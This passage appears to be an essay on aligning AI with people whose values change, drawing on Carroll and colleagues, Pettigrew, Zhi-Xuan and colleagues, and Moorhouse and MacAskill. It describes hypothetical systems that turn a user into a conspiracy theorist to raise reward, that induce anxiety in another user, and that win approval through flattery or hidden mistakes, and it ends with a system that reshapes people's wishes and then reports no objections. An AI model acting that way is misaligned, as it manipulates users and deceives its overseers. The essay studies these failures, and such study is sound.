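Aspirations also fall without anyone planning it. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that, like the fox's, have adapted to what is available. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have used them to argue that satisfied wants are a poor measure of how well someone's life is going. A woman who grew up where girls didn't go to school may not want an education. A survey would record her as satisfied, and a government that relied on it might conclude that she needed nothing.

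Other adaptations look sensible. A man who has lost a leg may take up chess and stop wanting to run marathons. It would be odd to tell him that he really still wants to run. Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences, and cases like this one make it hard to dismiss them all.

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the person would keep the preference if the missing option became available. If the woman tried school for a year and still didn't want it, we would have more reason to believe her. But a year at school might also change what she cares about, and she would then be judging by different values from the ones she started with.

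### Choosing for someone you haven't become yet

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, change what people care about in ways they can't foresee. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people deciding whether to have such an experience give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves.

Suppose a musician is thinking of becoming a banker. She now rates a life in music at 8 and a life in banking at 4. After ten years in a bank, she would rate banking at 9, and after ten more years of music, she would rate music at 7. If her present and future selves count equally, music scores 7.5 and banking 6.5. If her future self gets 80% of the weight, banking scores 8 and music 7.2. Banking scores higher whenever her future self gets more than two thirds of the weight.

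The calculation doesn't determine which weight she should use. It also assumes that a 9 from the banker means as much as a 9 from the musician would. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that treating a life as a series of separate selves ignores the practical unity that makes them one person.

Giving the earlier self the final say also has problems. In a discussion of his *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes mentions young radicals who tell their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative, but few of us think the friends should do it.

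### Which self should an assistant please?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the same problem for AI systems. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores everything with one reward function. In the paper's model, a person can be in several cognitive states, which include their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The system's actions can change the person's state as well as the world, so the person may give the same action a low score beforehand and a high one afterwards.

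In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob gives each step 10 points if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each step 100 points if the system shows him more and −100 if it leaves him alone.

Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 points and showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Over two steps, it leaves him alone, because that earns 20 points and showing him conspiracy theories earns 0. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a permanent change between them. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best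 average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Making the system more short-sighted doesn't always help. Clickbait gets a high score straight away and damages the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it.

The system could use Bob's original standard throughout. That would protect him from becoming a conspiracy theorist, but if he already was one, the system would keep him that way and pull him back if he began to change his mind. Asking him again every year might not help, because by then he would probably ask for more of the same.

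A fixed standard can also reward a system for changing what someone wants. Charlie always drinks 1 unit of water a day less than his target, so he drinks 1 when he wants to drink 2. A system that uses his original standard can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for 3 and drinks 2. That result is perfect by his original standard but scores −5 by his new one, because he still misses his target and is now anxious as well. Marta's planner lowered her aspiration to make her more satisfied, whereas Charlie's system raises his to get him to drink more.

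Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose standard counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards any influence that wins the final self's approval |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences, and can still reward influence |
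| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Can't help people improve their values beyond that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the plan leaves their development unchanged | Forbids all influence, and often leaves the system with nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Rewards clickbait |
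| Privileged reward | A standard the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every self the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

Some of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of finished answers, a method that Carroll and colleagues compare to the final reward objective. If flattery or a hidden mistake makes the reader approve, the training rewards it.

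The objective in the last row allows a plan only if every possible self would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. It would let the planner mend Marta's flat, since she would approve whichever aspiration she had. It would prevent Bob's system from showing him a conspiracy theory, but it would also rule out some kinds of influence that many people welcome.

For example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has some energy, she scores them at 100 and −100. Bob's scores are the same. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only these scores can give both answers. Someone could insist that the trainer should respect Diana's wishes and leave her alone too. Anyone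 who disagrees needs a reason that isn't in the scores, such as that exercise is good for her or that the conspiracy theories are false.

### Present wishes and better-informed ones

The simplest target for a good future is what people want now, which fixes the target at the date they are asked. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual ways of training chatbots on human preferences do something similar, because the training signal is fixed once developers have collected people's judgements, while users and the world keep changing.

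The main objection is that people at any date may be badly wrong. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) observes that since agriculture began, most people have lived in societies with grave wrongs such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and that even the victims often didn't recognise them as wrongs. If people in 1700 had been able to make their preferences permanent, we would still be living with the result.

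A defender can reply that people's present wishes include wishes about how they will change. Byrnes says he is happy for marriage and parenthood to alter his preferences. He has heard that occasional tobacco helps people concentrate, but he is terrified of trying it in case he becomes addicted. A target that included such wishes would allow some change, but it would still leave out changes that people can't yet imagine wanting but would be glad of afterwards.

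Another option is to aim for what people would want if they were better informed. If a hiker wants to cross a river and heads for a bridge, not knowing that it has collapsed, a good guide would send her another way. Ideal-advisor theories extend this idea to what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual person. Yudkowsky's proposal for humanity as a whole, coherent extrapolated volition (2004), is based on what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be.

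On this approach, people's wishes can change as long as the procedure for improving them stays the same. But nobody can consult the person with the improved wishes. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who would have to know and perceive everything. Byrnes complains that he would have no idea whether a future described to him matched humanity's extrapolated volition. Different procedures might also give different answers, since a person who read a thousand novels and then a thousand economics books might end up with different values from someone who read the economics books first.

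A defender can reply that we don't need the whole recipe to correct obvious mistakes, like the hiker's. Where several reasonable recipes agree, we can follow them without knowing which is best. Yudkowsky's proposal similarly relies on agreement, since it gives weight to what people's improved wishes have in common.

But more information can't settle every case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some changes in values don't come from learning or reasoning, so neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. The musician who becomes a banker may know exactly what both lives are like and just care about different things than before.

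### A list of goods

We could instead describe a good future by what it contains. Objective-list theories hold that some things make a life go better whether or not the person wants them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty as examples. The list and the relative importance of its items would have to stay fixed. A planner using the list would gain nothing by lowering Marta's aspirations, because it would measure her conditions directly.

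At present, choosing between this theory, hedonism and the view that wellbeing means getting what one wants makes little practical difference, because money, health and education help people on any of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the theories to have different practical implications once a civilisation can design new kinds of beings. It might create "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. A hedonist might think this an excellent use of resources, while someone who holds an objective list theory might see almost nothing of value in it.

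The usual objection to a list is that it can force goods on people who don't care about them. A hermit, for example, may be happy without friends. Defenders can reply that the list should contain opportunities, which is close to how Sen and Nussbaum respond to adaptive preferences. On this version, the hermit lacks nothing if he could have had friends and preferred not to, but the woman without schooling lacks something even if she is content. This works well for people like us, but it is less helpful for a happiness machine, because its designers could give it every opportunity on the list without giving it any wish to use them.

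### Norms that people agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should treat people's preferences as useful evidence about the values and reasons behind them, not as the ultimate target. They also think each system should follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road even when its passenger is in a hurry. A good personal assistant would help the musician find out more about life in music and in banking and leave the decision to her, without pretending to know which she should choose.

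The standards can change as society changes, as long as people have a fair way of agreeing on them. If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could follow the terms they would have accepted if they had bargained. When a system hardly affects anyone outside a group, that group can use its own standards. Where disagreement would be dangerous, they see reason to hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards. They also expect people to agree more easily on norms than on a single scale for ranking every possible outcome.

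A more serious problem is that some people might agree too readily. The woman without schooling may not bargain for schools, because she has learned not to want them. Future people and farm animals can't bargain at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour standards that nobody could reasonably reject, which would help in principle. But applying that test to the woman means judging what she would have reason to reject, and that requires some idea of her interests that doesn't come from her present wishes.

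Norms of this kind also leave much of the future open. The rules of the road don't tell drivers where to go.

### Rules for changing our minds

We could agree on rules for how people's values may change, instead of describing a final state. The rules might forbid deception, for example, and require that people can hear opposing arguments and go back if they regret a change. Bob's system would break these rules if it hid the evidence against the conspiracy theories. Diana's trainer could follow them by telling her in advance what it would do and letting her switch it off. Such rules can treat the two cases differently because they depend on how a change comes about, which the scores alone don't show.

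This may be close to what people care about in practice. One commenter on Byrnes's plan suggests that people who resist a change in their values usually distrust the process and don't much mind how large the change is. MacAskill's "viatopia" is a similar proposal for whole societies. It is a temporary state from which people could guide themselves towards a near-best future.

However, the rules themselves express values. A religious community may think that exposing its children to every opposing argument would corrupt them, and people who prize open debate can't show that the community is wrong just by appealing to the rules. It is also unclear where to draw the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence. One reply is that the first set of rules needn't be perfect, because it can include procedures for its own revision, as constitutions do.

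People might also follow good rules and end up with values that would appal us. A defender of the rules could say that our horror might be the mistake, just as an eighteenth-century slave owner might have been horrified by a society that had abolished slavery. But a defender could say the same about a future that really was appalling. Anyone who wants to exclude some outcomes, however people reach them, will have to specify more than the rules.

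### How much has to stay fixed?

Ruling out terrible futures requires much less agreement than choosing the best one. Hedonists and people who believe in an objective list of goods can disagree about happiness machines and still agree that a world of constant torture would be dreadful. Byrnes hopes for a future "much better than the world today". He thinks an optimal future would be a much narrower target, and says he has no plan for hitting it.

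Moorhouse and MacAskill think we could lose a lot by settling for a future that merely seems good. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, and animals suffer very little.

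Even this future might miss most of what was possible. If additional happy lives make the world better, this future may be far too small, since a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system. Its people might also create vast numbers of digital minds and treat them badly. Or they might be wrong about wellbeing and fill their world with happiness machines when friendship and knowledge matter, or the reverse.

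Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of a future's value as the product of many factors. Suppose there are five, and a future scores 80% on each. Its value is 0.8⁵, or about 33% of the maximum, so it isn't mostly great. If it scores 100% on four factors and 10% on the fifth, its average score is 82% but its value is 10% of the maximum.

If the factors added up instead, both futures would be mostly great, so the argument depends heavily on multiplying them. Multiplying is natural for some factors. On the view that total wellbeing is what matters, a population's value is its size times its average wellbeing, and a huge population is worth little if its members are barely happy. Multiplying is less natural for knowledge and beauty, because a world with no art could still contain a great deal of worthwhile science.

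Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. They measure value by gambles. If a near-best future is more than twice as good as some other future, then a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. On their view, we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Many people would refuse that gamble. They may be failing to grasp how good the best futures could be, or they may think a common-sense utopia already has more than 60% of the value of a near-best future.

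A future with only a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren or hollow, as a reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might have only a tiny fraction of that value.

People who disagree about the best future might also be able to share resources. Suppose hedonists value a world of happiness machines at 100 and a world of rich human lives at 2, while supporters of an objective list value them the other way round. If each group gets half the resources, and value is proportional to resources, both groups value the result at 50 + 1 = 51, which is just enough for a mostly great future. With five groups who each care about something different, the figure falls to 20 + 1.6 = 21.6. Sharing works even less well when one group objects to what another does with its share. Moorhouse and MacAskill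 note that, from some environmentalist perspectives, settling other star systems at all might be a catastrophe.

If the best futures are a narrow target, a detailed description written today would probably miss it, which is a reason to leave room for people to revise their values. But values that drift without guidance would probably miss it too, so people would need to keep enough fixed to notice and correct mistakes.

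Even the agreement about terrible futures needs protection. A system that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist might also be able to produce people who approve of a terrible future, and it could then report that nobody objected. People therefore need to decide which futures to rule out before anyone can change what they want.
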